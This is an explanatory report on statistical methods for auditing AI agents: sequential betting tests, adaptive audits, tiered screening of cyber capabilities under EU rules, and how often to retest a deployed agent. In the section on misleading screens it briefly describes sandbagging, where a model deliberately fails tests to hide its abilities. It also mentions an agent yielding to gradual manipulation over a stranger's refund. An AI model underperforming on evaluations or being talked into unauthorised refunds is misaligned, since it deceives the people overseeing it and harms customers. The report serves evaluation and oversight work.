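Weighting corrects for which cases the airline chose, but not for when it stopped testing. Suppose the airline will release an agent after 59 clean trials, which put the upper bound on its failure rate at 5%. An agent that fails 5% of the time has a 4.8% chance of passing all 59. But if the airline ran up to 12 batches and relied on the first clean one, the agent's chance of release would be 45%. If the airline restarted the count after every failure, the agent would reach 59 clean trials in a row after about 390 trials on average.

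The same problem affects *p-values*. A p-value is the chance of getting results at least as extreme as those observed if the claim being tested, called the *null hypothesis*, is true. If the number of trials is fixed in advance, a tester who rejects the claim when the p-value is below 5% will reject a true claim 5% of the time. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) notes that ordinary p-values and confidence intervals lose their guarantees if the results determine when testing stops. A tester who checks the p-value after every trial and can run any number of trials will eventually reject even a true claim.

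Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, compared ways to detect whether a model treats two groups of people differently, using models trained on data about loans, incomes and health insurance. Running an ordinary test on each new batch of results without adjustment produced false alarms more than half the time in some cases, although they had set the tests to allow at most 1% to 10%. Halving the permitted error rate for each new batch prevented the excess false alarms when the model and population stayed the same, but it made the test slow to find real unfairness. A test based on betting kept false alarms within the limit and was almost always faster at any given false-alarm rate.

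### Betting against the agent

In a betting test, an imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the claim is false. The odds are set so that the gambler can't expect to make money if the claim is true, so a large profit is evidence against the claim. Statisticians call the record of the gambler's wealth an *e-process*. If the claim is true, the gambler's average wealth on stopping can't exceed 1, whatever rule the gambler uses to decide when to stop.

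Suppose the claim is that the agent handles at least 83% of conversations correctly, and the gambler bets that its accuracy is 73%. Each failure multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.27/0.17, or about 1.59, and each pass multiplies it by 0.73/0.83, or about 0.88. If the agent's accuracy is exactly 83%, the average multiplier is 0.17 × 1.59 + 0.83 × 0.88, which is 1. If its accuracy is higher, the gambler loses money on average.

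After 8 failures and 4 passes, the gambler's wealth is 1.59⁸ × 0.88⁴, or about 24. By *Ville's inequality*, a theorem in probability, the chance that wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α if the claim is true. With α at 5%, the threshold is 20, so the airline can reject the claim after these 12 trials. It could have checked the gambler's wealth after every trial without weakening the guarantee.

The size of the bet affects how quickly the gambler wins. If the airline tests a group of conversations that the agent handles correctly 58% of the time, this bet reaches 20 after roughly 25 to 30 trials on average, compared with about 100 trials at 73%. At 80%, the gambler tends to lose money even though the agent is still below the standard, because this bet breaks even at about 78%. Failing to reach the threshold is therefore weak evidence that the agent is good enough. A gambler who never bet would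 raise no false alarms but would also find no faults. More generally, according to *Bayes, E-values and Testing*, a valid e-process can have no power to detect anything.

Like the test in *AgentAssay*, a betting test can roughly halve the number of trials by stopping early. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a textbook by Aaditya Ramdas and Ruodu Wang, explains that if the evidence is promising but inconclusive, another team can also run more trials and multiply its result by the first team's. The guarantee holds only if everyone includes every result and chooses each bet before seeing the outcome, so an airline that dropped the batches with disappointing results would lose it.

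### Testing the agent and the audit together

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use betting to interpret tests in which an auditor picks each case in light of earlier results. The auditor can be a person or a program. They don't try to estimate average performance, because that would require known selection probabilities. They test two claims instead:

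- The *model's null* is that the system meets a required accuracy on every group of inputs above a minimum size. In their experiments, a group had to make up at least 5% of all inputs.
- The *auditor's null* is that, within a set number of trials m, the auditor will home in on groups that fall below the required accuracy.

Rejecting the model's null shows that a failure mode exists, while rejecting the auditor's null means that the system has passed this particular audit. These claims can't both be true, so the two tests can share the same data, each with a threshold of 20, without raising the overall chance of a false conclusion above 5%.

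The bet described above tests the model's null. The auditor can choose any group, because if the null is true, no group gives the gambler favourable odds. But the auditor then has to draw a case from that group at random. An auditor who kept repeating one refund scenario that always fails could build up a lot of wealth without showing that any sizeable group was below standard.

The minimum size also determines which faults count. Requests for a stranger's refund make up 0.1% of the airline's conversations, so with a 5% minimum, the agent could mishandle all of them and the model's null hypothesis would still be true. The airline could lower the minimum or run a separate audit of refund requests.

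Zhou and colleagues improve the basic bet in two ways. The first estimates the failure rate from earlier results and adjusts the next bet to match. The second holds back part of the starting money for bets that begin later, since an auditor may need time to find a weak group. If the first 40 trials all passed, money bet from the start would have shrunk to 0.6% of its value, but the reserve would be untouched.

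An auditor can find a failure mode at any time but can't reliably pass an agent early. Suppose m is 40 and the agent has done well for 30 trials. The auditor might find a weak group at trial 40 and keep testing it, or might never find one. The first 30 results are the same in both cases, so a test that stopped there would be equally likely to pass the agent in either. A valid test can wrongly pass the agent at most 5% of the time in the first case, so it can pass the agent at most 5% of the time in the second. Zhou and colleagues prove that this limit applies to every valid test before trial m.

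From trial m onwards, a gambler can bet that the agent is doing well. If the required accuracy is 83% and the gambler bets on 93%, each pass multiplies wealth by 1.12 and each failure by 0.41. Wealth reaches 20 after 27 passes in a row, so if m is 40, the agent can pass the audit at trial 66 at the earliest. Passing the audit only rejects the claim that every group the auditor chose from trial 40 onwards was below standard, so one of those groups could still be a failure mode.

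### How the method performed

Zhou and colleagues first tried the method on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. They simulated the answers rather than testing an AI system, and set the chance of a correct answer for each type of question, so they knew whether a failure mode existed. Biology and physics always met the required accuracy of 85%. Chemistry met it in one version of the simulation but fell short in three others, where its accuracy ranged by question level from 25% to 40%, from 50% to 75%, and from 60% to 77%.

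The main auditor was a program that trained small neural networks to predict accuracy from the text of a question, and retrained them after every result. If the 5% of questions with the lowest predicted accuracy fell below the standard, the program tested those. Otherwise, it explored more widely. The researchers ran 100 simulated audits of each version, using up to 250 questions in each audit.

Auditors found failure modes most often when they adjusted their bets to earlier results and held money in reserve. An auditor who already knew which group was weak needed only 15 to 25 questions. Auditors who followed a plan fixed in advance did much worse and often passed systems that had a failure mode. When there was no failure mode, the methods usually passed the system, and Zhou and colleagues report no false alarms. Adaptive auditors needed more questions to pass a good system than auditors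 with fixed plans did, because they kept finding the questions that the system answered least accurately.

In another version of the audit, a language model wrote the questions. The verdict then applies only to the kinds of questions that model tends to write, which may differ from those real users ask. An airline that generates its own test scenarios would have to state the same limit when reporting its results.

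The other main experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' lives, such as housing problems and drug use, from clinical notes. Human experts had already labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 answers to compare. The system agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. A test of the average would have missed the 11 categories that fell below the required 83%.

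The adaptive auditor started without information about the system's accuracy in each category, but over time it concentrated on the weak ones. The correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor chose it was −0.84. The best bet was the same as in the first experiment. Among the methods tested, only an auditor given some of the weak categories in advance needed fewer answers to detect the problem.

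These results are good evidence that an adaptive audit can find a large weakness with few labels, but they provide less evidence about small or rare ones. Each category made up only 3.6% of the answers, below the 5% minimum for a failure mode, so even the worst category could not count as one by itself. The clinical data also had no version without weak categories, so the evidence about false alarms comes from the mathematics and the simulations.

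### What a pass from a weak auditor is worth

A pass depends heavily on the auditor's skill. If the airline's auditor asked only about baggage fees, the agent could pass the audit and still mishandle every refund. Zhou and colleagues warn against using such a pass to claim that a system is reliable everywhere. They prove that if the auditor is certain to eventually find a failure mode whenever one exists, the model's null and the auditor's null become exact opposites as the budget grows without limit. Even sampling at random and learning from the results can meet that condition. But the proof doesn't establish how many trials are enough, so an audit with 40 or 400 trials can't rely on it.

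Kaur calculates how much evidence of safety a search provides when it finds nothing. If an auditor would find harmful behaviour in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, a clean audit divides the odds that the system is unsafe by 9. If unsafe systems failed 0.1% of a fixed benchmark's prompts and acceptable ones failed half as many, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence. If the auditor would instead find harm in 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones, a clean audit divides the odds by only 1.5, and if the two rates are equal, it provides no evidence. An auditor therefore can't be judged only by how often it provokes failures.

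These rates are invented, and an evaluator would have to measure the real ones. The airline could plant known faults in copies of its agent, such as a wrong refund limit, and count how often the auditor found them. It could also give the auditor copies that its staff had checked thoroughly. But somebody had to think of each planted fault, so the auditor may be worse at finding faults that nobody expected.

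### When the agent changes during testing

All these methods except one version of the betting test assume that the agent stays the same. If the airline updated its agent after 2,000 of 3,000 clean trials, only the last 1,000 would describe the current version, and the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.3% instead of 0.1%. Kossen and colleagues state that the model must not change during active testing. If it changed, the weighted average would describe a mix of versions that no customer used. Zhou and colleagues assume that repeated responses to the same input come from a single probability distribution, which a model update would change.

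Chugg and colleagues show that a betting test can remain valid after a change if the tester restates the null hypothesis from "the model is fair" to "the model is fair at every point during the audit". The bets and the threshold stay the same. In one experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting test's guarantee still held, while the batch test with the halved error rates sometimes exceeded its error limit.

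The conclusion is weaker, however, because if the airline's wealth reached 24 over several versions of its agent, it would know only that at least one version had fallen below the standard, and it might have already repaired that version. The airline might also be slow to notice that a new version was worse. If 40 passes had reduced its wealth to 0.6% of the original stake, and an update then created a group with 58% accuracy, the fixed bet would need about 68 more trials of that group to reach the threshold, compared with about 25 from a fresh start.

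A pass is harder to carry over, because an update could create a weakness the auditor has had no chance to find. Repairing faults as soon as they appear causes the same problem, since every repair makes a new version. The airline should therefore keep the agent fixed during an audit where it can, record the version used in every trial, and, after an update, restart with a wealth of 1 and a count of zero clean trials. Customers can also change what they ask for while the agent stays the same, and the airline can't detect that drift from version numbers.

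## Cheap screening tests before costly ones

An airline that restarts its audit after every update will soon want a cheaper test to show whether it needs the full audit. In *tiered evaluation*, the evaluator runs a cheap test, called a *screen*, on every system, and runs a costly test only if the screen's result is worrying or unclear.

The method is best suited to testing for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into computer systems. In the airline's tests, a failure meant that the agent had done something wrong, but in a capability test, a failure is reassuring because it suggests that the model can't do the harmful task. Tiering relies on a model that fails an easy version of a task being unlikely to succeed at a hard version. For example, a model that can't exploit a software flaw when the evaluator tells it which file to look in probably can't find and exploit one in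 a whole program by itself.

A cheap test can reveal a fault in the airline's agent, but passing it doesn't show that the agent is safe. An agent that refuses a blunt request for a stranger's refund may still give in to a customer who builds up to the request over ten messages, as Sonnet 4.6 sometimes did in the more realistic audits.

### What a screen saves and what it can miss

Suppose an evaluator has 100 AI systems to check. A screen costs 1 per system, and a full test costs 20 and never makes a mistake. Giving every system the full test costs 2,000. If the evaluator screens every system and gives the full test only to the 30 that the screen flags, the screens cost 100 and the full tests cost 600, for a total of 700.

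Suppose that 10 of the 100 systems are dangerous and the screen misses one. Tiering saves 1,300, the price of 65 full tests, so it is worthwhile only if the miss costs less than that. If a full test cost $3,000, the saving would be $195,000, and a serious cyberattack could easily cost more.

The evaluator can reduce the risk of a miss by flagging more systems. If the screen flagged 50 instead of 30, tiered testing would cost 1,100. If the extra 20 included the dangerous system that the screen missed, the additional 400 would be worth spending whenever a miss costs more than 400.

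Adding a middle test can lower the cost of testing, but it can also miss dangerous systems. Suppose it costs 5 per system, and the evaluator gives it to the 30 flagged systems and sends 15 of them on to the full test. The total testing cost falls from 700 to 550. But if the middle test catches only 90% of the nine dangerous systems that reach it, it misses 0.9 of a system on average, so adding it is worthwhile only if a miss costs less than about 167.

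These calculations depend on how often the screen misses a dangerous system, which is hard to measure. If a miss cost 10,000, the screen would be worthwhile only if it missed fewer than 1.3% of dangerous systems. To establish that by the formula for clean trials, the evaluator would have to try the screen on about 230 systems known to be dangerous and see it catch every one. If it caught all of 10, the evaluator could conclude only that the miss rate is below 26%.

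### Suitable, necessary and balanced

A regulator that can require tests must also decide how much testing it may fairly demand. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, answer with *proportionality*, a principle of European Union law that requires any measure the EU imposes to be suitable, necessary and balanced. Nine of them work at the European AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, though they write in a personal capacity.

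A *suitable* test provides at least a minimum amount of information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues suggest four criteria: the test should resemble real conditions, detect meaningful changes in performance, relate to the specific risk, and follow good measurement practice. A test that every model passes or every model fails is poor at detecting changes in performance.

A test is *necessary* if no other test is at least as informative and less burdensome. The burden includes the cost of developing and running the test, and how intrusive it is, such as whether it requires access to sensitive parts of the model.

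A test is *balanced* if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit. This depends on how dangerous the model seems, how certain that estimate is, how large the provider is, and whether the provider created its own constraints. For example, a company that set itself a tight release date would have a weaker complaint about a slow test.

A graph of burden against effectiveness can show the last two conditions. As the European Commission (2026) explains, each curve is a type of test and each point is a specific version of it, perhaps with more samples. The *frontier* consists of the tests for which no other test gives at least as much information for less burden. The table gives invented scores for four tests, with a minimum effectiveness of 20.

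| Test | Burden | Effectiveness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice quiz | 1 | 10 | Not suitable |
| Task with hints | 2 | 40 | On the frontier |
| Realistic task, few samples | 10 | 35 | Not necessary |
| Realistic task, many samples | 20 | 80 | On the frontier |

The small realistic test can be eliminated because the task with hints gives more information at a fifth of the burden. The balancing is then a choice between the remaining two tests.

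Real tests don't have a single effectiveness score. One may be more realistic and another more precise, and Mougan and colleagues accept that someone has to judge whether such differences matter. Effectiveness also depends on the model. If a weak model completely fails a task even with hints, that may be enough to show that it lacks the capability, but the same task may reveal almost nothing about a strong model. This is the main argument for tiering, since evaluators don't know whether a model is weak or strong until they run the screening test.

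### Three tests of hacking ability

Mougan and colleagues apply the argument to an attacker who uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three published benchmarks in rising order of cost.

*HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2024) tested models on a version of the Nginx web server with 14 deliberately planted flaws. (Mavroudis also co-wrote the proportionality paper.) Each model received the file containing the flaw and the name of the error to trigger, and had up to 15 attempts. o3-mini solved 10 of the 14 tasks for $8.47 in total, while GPT-4.5 solved 7 for $327.

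*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 25 real software systems with 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. An agent had to detect a flaw without being told what it was, exploit a flaw from a description, or repair one. Much of the effort goes into preparation, because adding a system or task can take tens of hours of manual work.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 past flaws from 188 projects. For each flaw, the agent receives a short description and the code from before the repair, and must write an input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one. A full run cost about $3,000 in model fees, even with extended reasoning turned off.

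CyberGym also has a random subset of 300 tasks, which would cost about $600 to run. For a model that solves 20% of tasks, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points on the subset and 2 on the full set, so the evaluator has to decide whether the extra precision is worth $2,400. HonestCyberEval has only 14 tasks, so its estimates are much less precise. A model that solved 7 of them could have a true success rate anywhere from 23% to 77%.

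Mougan and colleagues suggest that a regulator might require HonestCyberEval first and move to BountyBench or CyberGym if there are signs of higher risk. They treat success on HonestCyberEval as only a weak warning, because the model gets so much help, but they consider failure informative.

However, the three benchmarks don't get steadily harder as they get more expensive. CyberGym costs the most to run, but its main task describes the flaw and asks only for a crash, while BountyBench's detection task gives no description. A model could fail BountyBench's detection task and still do well on CyberGym.

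The premise is more convincing when the hard test is the easy one with some of the help removed. CyberGym has four levels that differ in how much help the model gets. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the flaws when it had the description and 3.5% when it had only the code. An evaluator could screen a model at the level with the most help, which includes the repair, and remove help only if the model succeeds.

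### When a failed screen is misleading

A model can score below its ability on a screening test if the evaluator does too little *elicitation*, which means bringing out what a model can do, for example by giving it better tools or more time to reason. On CyberGym's 300-task subset, GPT-5 solved 7.7% of tasks with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning. An evaluator who cleared any model that scored below 10% would have cleared GPT-5 with minimal reasoning but tested it further with high reasoning.

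The software around the model matters just as much. In BountyBench, o3 detected 12.5% of flaws and repaired 90% of them when it ran in OpenAI's own coding agent. In an agent that Zhang and colleagues built, it detected none and repaired 35%. OpenAI's agent did better even though it refused 14.1% of tasks on safety grounds, compared with 0.37% for the other agent. On CyberGym, o4-mini scored poorly partly because it often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, which an attacker could give.

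Screening tests are especially prone to weak elicitation, because limiting the model's reasoning and using simple software are obvious ways to cut costs. An evaluator with a small budget would do better to run fewer tasks and give the model more help with each. The score would be less precise, but a screen only needs to show whether the model can do the task at all.

A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. It would then get the same score as a model that can't exploit the flaw. Simple, artificial tasks may be the easiest for a model to recognise as tests. The illustration above assumes that misses happen by chance, but with sandbagging, the screen would be most likely to miss the most capable systems. Repeating the screen wouldn't help, since a model that hid its ability once could do so every time.

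Screens also become *saturated*, meaning models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. HonestCyberEval was nearly saturated from the start, because o1-preview, a model from September 2024, solved 13 of its 14 tasks. A saturated screen wastes money, although it doesn't clear dangerous models. If the screen flagged all 100 systems in the illustration, tiered testing would cost 2,100, more than skipping the screen.

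Saturation is more serious in the most demanding test, because there is nothing harder to try next. The best score in the original CyberGym experiments was 22%. By June 2026, four months after the proportionality paper, Claude Mythos Preview had essentially saturated the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). A benchmark can be saturated below 100% if some of its tasks are faulty, and Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions were too vague. Mythos Preview performed similarly to GPT-5.5 on several nearly saturated benchmarks, but was much better at exploiting flaws on newer, harder ones.

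*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (Axios, 2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." Evaluators therefore have to keep adding harder tests, such as *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), which covers the whole process from discovering a flaw to repairing it. The previous hardest test can then be used for screening, though a full CyberGym run would be an expensive screening test.

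### The answer from precaution

Mougan and colleagues respond to some of these problems with the *precautionary principle*, a principle of EU law that supports acting on a serious risk before the evidence is complete. They say evaluators should move to a more demanding test if the screen is inconclusive, saturated or suggestive of higher risk, and continue until they are confident enough in their estimate. Reaching that confidence should carry considerable weight against the burden of further tests, so a provider couldn't avoid a test just by citing its cost.

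This works well for saturation, which an evaluator can see in the scores. It also helps with weak elicitation if the evaluator knows that the model could have had better tools. It works less well against sandbagging, because a system that fails convincingly would make the evaluator confident in the wrong conclusion. The evaluator could guard against this by giving the full test to a few cleared systems chosen at random. In the illustration, testing 7 of the 70 cleared systems would cost 140 and have a one-in-ten chance of including the dangerous one. This check helps only if sandbagging is harder on the full test than on the screen.

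The rule also doesn't specify how much confidence is enough. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that AI companies decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating them. For a tiered evaluation, the most useful disclosure would be the score that clears a model, set before screening begins.

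### What the EU Code requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for providers to meet their duties under the AI Act. According to the European Commission, its Safety and Security chapter covers risks from the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, so it might cover the airline's model supplier, but not the airline.

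The Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has providers run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at points they choose during a model's life. The results can lead to broader or deeper testing, but a good result doesn't replace the full risk assessment that providers must complete before putting a model on the market. The Code therefore uses cheap tests mainly to decide when extra scrutiny is needed, while Mougan and colleagues would also treat a model's clear failure on a cheap test as ruling out elevated risk.

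The full assessment must meet much stricter standards. Providers must use up-to-date methods to reduce the risk of weak elicitation and sandbagging, and match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. Under the Code, 20 working days is an appropriate time for most evaluations. Lighter-touch tests are exempt from these standards, so they are the most likely to miss a dangerous capability. A miss would matter most before release, when a company's own staff may already be using the model.

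Cheap tests can reduce the later work in one case. A provider may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed if three conditions hold:

- The provider doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher on light-weight benchmarks of general ability and of the specific risk, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
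- The provider knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

The provider can then skip independent external evaluation for that risk. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the proportionality paper, gives the example of a company releasing three models called Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it can spend most of its testing effort on Opus.

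These light-weight benchmarks must meet the full standards for rigour and elicitation, which makes them more trustworthy than the lighter-touch tests. But they can still saturate. Two models with nearly perfect scores would look equally safe, as GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview did on some benchmarks, even if one were much more capable. The Code partly guards against this by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks and a safety margin for measurement error.

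The chapter lets smaller companies give less detail in their reports to the AI Office and assign oversight to one person instead of a committee, but it doesn't lower the standard of testing. They can also ask the AI Office for help with external evaluations and with monitoring after release. Mougan and colleagues would go somewhat further by weighing a test's burden against the provider's size. That could justify a cheaper test for a small company, although a dangerous model can do as much harm whoever built it. The price of running a benchmark is unlikely to be the main difficulty, since a company that can afford to train one of the most advanced models can afford $3,000 for CyberGym. Finding qualified evaluators may be harder.

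The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and can demand documents and run its own evaluations. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The AI Office must act proportionately, so it would have to be able to justify requiring a costly test when a cheaper one would provide the same information.

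## How often to test a deployed system

Every test result so far applies to the agent as it was when the airline tested it. After release, the agent's behaviour can change even if the airline doesn't modify it, because a supplier may alter the underlying model or customers may start asking for different things. The *evaluation interval* is the time between one round of testing and the next. Shortening it raises the cost of testing but leaves less time for *drift*, the change since the last test, to cause harm. A known change to the agent needs its own test, so the regular schedule is mainly for catching unannounced changes.

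### When behaviour drifts a little each week

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, derive the best interval between tests for an agent whose reliability changes by a small, unpredictable amount each week. They measure reliability in standard deviations of the scores reviewers give individual conversations. Each week's change has variance q. The changes are independent, so their variances add, and s weeks after a test, drift has added qs to the variance of the airline's estimate.

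This uncertainty costs money because the airline acts on the estimate. If the agent is worse than estimated, too few clerks check refunds, and if it is better, the airline pays for checks it doesn't need. Zhang and Esposito assume that the loss grows with the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The average squared error is the variance, so the expected weekly loss is κ times the variance, where κ is the weekly loss per unit of variance.

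If the airline tests every h weeks, the variance added by drift rises from zero just after a test to qh just before the next one, and averages qh/2. If a round of testing costs c, the average weekly cost is

c/h + κqh/2.

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. The total is lowest when its derivative, −c/h² + κq/2, is zero, which gives

h = √(2c/(κq)).

Suppose a round costs $5,000, including the staff time that the airline's $10,800 budget for trials left out. Let κ be $100,000, so that an error of 0.1 standard deviations costs $1,000 a week. Let q be 0.0074, a value based on Zhang and Esposito's data. The best interval is then √(10,000/740), or about 3.7 weeks.

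| Interval | Testing, per week | Loss from drift, per week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $5,000 | $370 | $5,370 |
| 1.8 weeks | $2,720 | $680 | $3,400 |
| 3.7 weeks | $1,360 | $1,360 | $2,720 |
| 7.4 weeks | $680 | $2,720 | $3,400 |
| 26 weeks | $192 | $9,620 | $9,812 |

Doubling or halving the best interval raises the total by 25%. More generally, multiplying the interval by r multiplies the total by (r + 1/r)/2, so the total rises only slightly unless the interval is far from the best one. The square root also reduces the effect of errors in the inputs. If its estimate of κ were four times too high, the airline would test twice as often as it should and pay 25% more than necessary.

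The formula leaves out the uncertainty that remains just after a test, which depends on how many conversations are scored. Zhang and Esposito give a longer formula that includes it. With 300 conversations per round and the variation they found between conversations, the longer formula also gives about 3.7 weeks. With 30 conversations at the same price, it gives 3.1 weeks, because the airline would need to combine results from several rounds to get a good estimate.

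### When a fault appears suddenly

A supplier's update could also break the agent's refund rules overnight. Suppose such faults occur at random, λ a week on average, and each costs L a week until a test reveals it. If faults are much rarer than tests, a fault lasts h/2 weeks on average, half the interval between tests. The average weekly cost is then c/h + λLh/2, which is lowest when h = √(2c/(λL)). With one fault every 50 weeks on average, costing $37,000 a week, the best interval is 3.7 weeks, the same as before.

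Factories faced this problem long before AI developers did. In 1956, Acheson Duncan published an economic model of the *control chart*, a graph of regular samples that shows when a machine has gone out of adjustment. *Determining the most appropiate [sic] sampling interval for a Shewhart X-chart* (1986) uses Duncan's model to relate the sampling interval to how often the machine currently goes out of adjustment, and proposes changing the interval when that rate changes. Under the square-root formula, if the airline's supplier started causing faults four times as often, the airline should test twice as often.

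Real tests also raise false alarms and miss faults. Deeb and Hryniewicz (2008), in *An approximate economically optimal inspection interval for production processes*, include both. Let α be the chance of a false alarm, A the cost of investigating one, and β the chance that a test misses a fault. For a long production run in which repairs save much more than they or the false alarms cost, their formula is approximately

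h = √(2(c + αA)(1 − β)/(λL(1 + β))).

False alarms make each test more expensive, which lengthens the best interval between tests. Missed faults shorten it, because a fault can survive several tests. If the airline's tests raised a false alarm 10% of the time, each false alarm cost $10,000, and the tests missed 20% of faults, the best interval would fall from 3.7 weeks to 3.3.

Deeb and Hryniewicz compared their shortcut with exact solutions and found that it always gave a slightly shorter interval. In one case where inspection was expensive, the shortcut gave an interval of 0.42 times the average time between faults, compared with the exact 0.51, but using it reduced the benefit of inspecting by only about 1%.

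Nuclear plants have standby pumps and generators that can fail without anyone noticing until the next test or an emergency. *Nuclear plant reliability analysis* explains that testing them too often can also make them less available, by taking them out of service or wearing them out. *Optimum Test Intervals for Online Testing* (Lofgren, Varcolik and Vesely, 1981), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, calculates the interval that keeps a component available for the most time. If a component fails at a rate of λ an hour and is tested every T hours, and each test takes it out of service for τ hours, it is unavailable for about λT/2 + τ/T of the time. The best interval is √(2τ/λ), the same formula with lost hours in place of dollars.

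With one failure per 10,000 hours and a ten-hour test, the best interval is 447 hours, or about 19 days. Any interval from 287 to 697 hours keeps unavailability within 10% of the minimum. In another example, Lofgren and colleagues know the failure rate only to within about a factor of three either way, so the best interval could be from 894 to 2,828 hours. They conclude that the plant should test about every one or two months rather than once a year, which is precise enough for many decisions.

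A test can also cause harm. Kim, Martorell and colleagues (1992), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Surveillance Test Intervals Including Test-Caused Risks*, developed ways to measure the risk from tests that shut down a reactor unexpectedly or wear out equipment, and compared that risk with the risk the tests remove. For the airline, a test run on the live bookings system could cancel a real passenger's flight. The airline should include that risk in c, or run the tests on a copy of the system.

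A fault also keeps causing losses after a test finds it, until it is repaired. *When to Retrain* (2026) points out that an outdated model keeps making predictions while its replacement is in training. If a repair takes three weeks, each fault lasts three weeks longer however often the airline tests, so the best interval between tests stays the same. But in the illustration the delay adds $2,220 a week to the losses, more than the $1,360 lost while faults wait for a test. The airline would gain more by halving the repair time than by testing more often.

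### Several failure modes on one budget

The airline can test for some failure modes more often than others. Let rᵢ be the risk from failure mode i, meaning the rate at which new faults appear times the weekly loss from each, and let cᵢ be the cost of testing for it once. If the airline tests for it fᵢ times a week, the average loss from undetected faults is rᵢ/(2fᵢ) a week.

The airline wants to minimise the sum of these losses while keeping its total spending on tests, the sum of all the cᵢfᵢ, within its budget, B. At the best allocation, another dollar must save the same amount wherever the airline spends it. Otherwise, the airline could reduce its losses by moving money from one failure mode to another. Increasing fᵢ slightly saves rᵢ/(2fᵢ²) per extra test, or rᵢ/(2cᵢfᵢ²) per dollar. For the saving per dollar to be equal across failure modes, fᵢ must be proportional to √(rᵢ/cᵢ).

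A failure mode that is 100 times as risky as another, and costs the same to test, should get 10 times as many tests. If two failure modes are equally risky but one costs four times as much to test, it should get half as many tests. The number of tests should rise more slowly than the risk because each extra test of the same failure mode brings less benefit than the one before.

Suppose the airline can run at most 44 tests a year. Refund faults and baggage-fee faults each arise about once every ten years, but each week a fault goes undetected costs $100,000 for a refund fault and $1,000 for a baggage-fee fault.

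| Rule | Refund tests a year | Baggage tests a year | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 22 | 22 | $11,900 |
| Proportional to risk | 43.6 | 0.4 | $11,900 |
| Proportional to the square root of risk | 40 | 4 | $7,150 |

Under this model, testing in proportion to risk does exactly as badly as ignoring risk, for any number of failure modes with equal test costs. Reid advises that a risk scoring 9 shouldn't get nine times the testing of a risk scoring 1. Under the square-root rule, it should get three times as much if the scores are proportional to expected losses.

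The rule assumes that each failure mode has its own tests. In practice, much of the cost may come from setting up a round, however many scenarios it includes. The airline could then test refunds in every round and baggage fees in every tenth round.

### Drift in a real agent

To use the drift formula, the airline needs a value for q, and few companies have published one. Zhang and Esposito estimated q for an AI agent that interviews job applicants by voice and video for micro1, a recruitment company. From March to August 2026, the agent held roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week. Reviewers watched recordings of 2,611 of these interviews, in 14 batches about two weeks apart. They used a checklist to score each interview in nine areas, such as the structure of the conversation and how quickly the agent replied. Zhang and Esposito averaged the nine scores into one index.

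The researchers first had to separate changes in the agent from differences between reviewers, known as *rater effects*. Reviewer A scored recordings in every batch. Reviewer B joined in late May and scored interviews from the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than Reviewer A on average. That gap is larger than the agent's improvement over the whole study, which was 0.53 standard deviations.

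Because of the new reviewer, B, the raw average showed little of the agent's improvement. By 10 August, B was scoring 43% of the recordings, which lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79, or 0.34. The agent had improved by 0.48 since 9 May, but the raw average had risen by only 0.13. Over the whole study, raw scores rose by 0.002 standard deviations a month, compared with 0.10 after adjusting for the reviewers.

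The adjustment works because both reviewers scored recordings from the same batches, so they were scoring the same agent. It assumes that the company didn't give one reviewer harder interviews and that the gap between their scores stays constant. The gap varied from 0.53 to 0.90 between batches, so the adjustment is approximate, but reviewer A's scores alone show a similar trend of 0.12 a month.

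How much stricter B was than A depended on what they were scoring, so adjusting all of a strict reviewer's scores by the same amount wouldn't be enough. B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter on how quickly the agent replied, but only 0.13 stricter on conversation structure. B was more lenient about critical failures, such as lost data or a dropped call, and flagged them in 2.0% of recordings, compared with 5.0% for A.

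If the airline mistook the effect of a new reviewer for a change in the agent, it would overestimate q and test too often. It could avoid this by having at least one person score part of every batch and giving some conversations to two people. Zhang and Esposito advise treating each version of a judge model as a separate reviewer.

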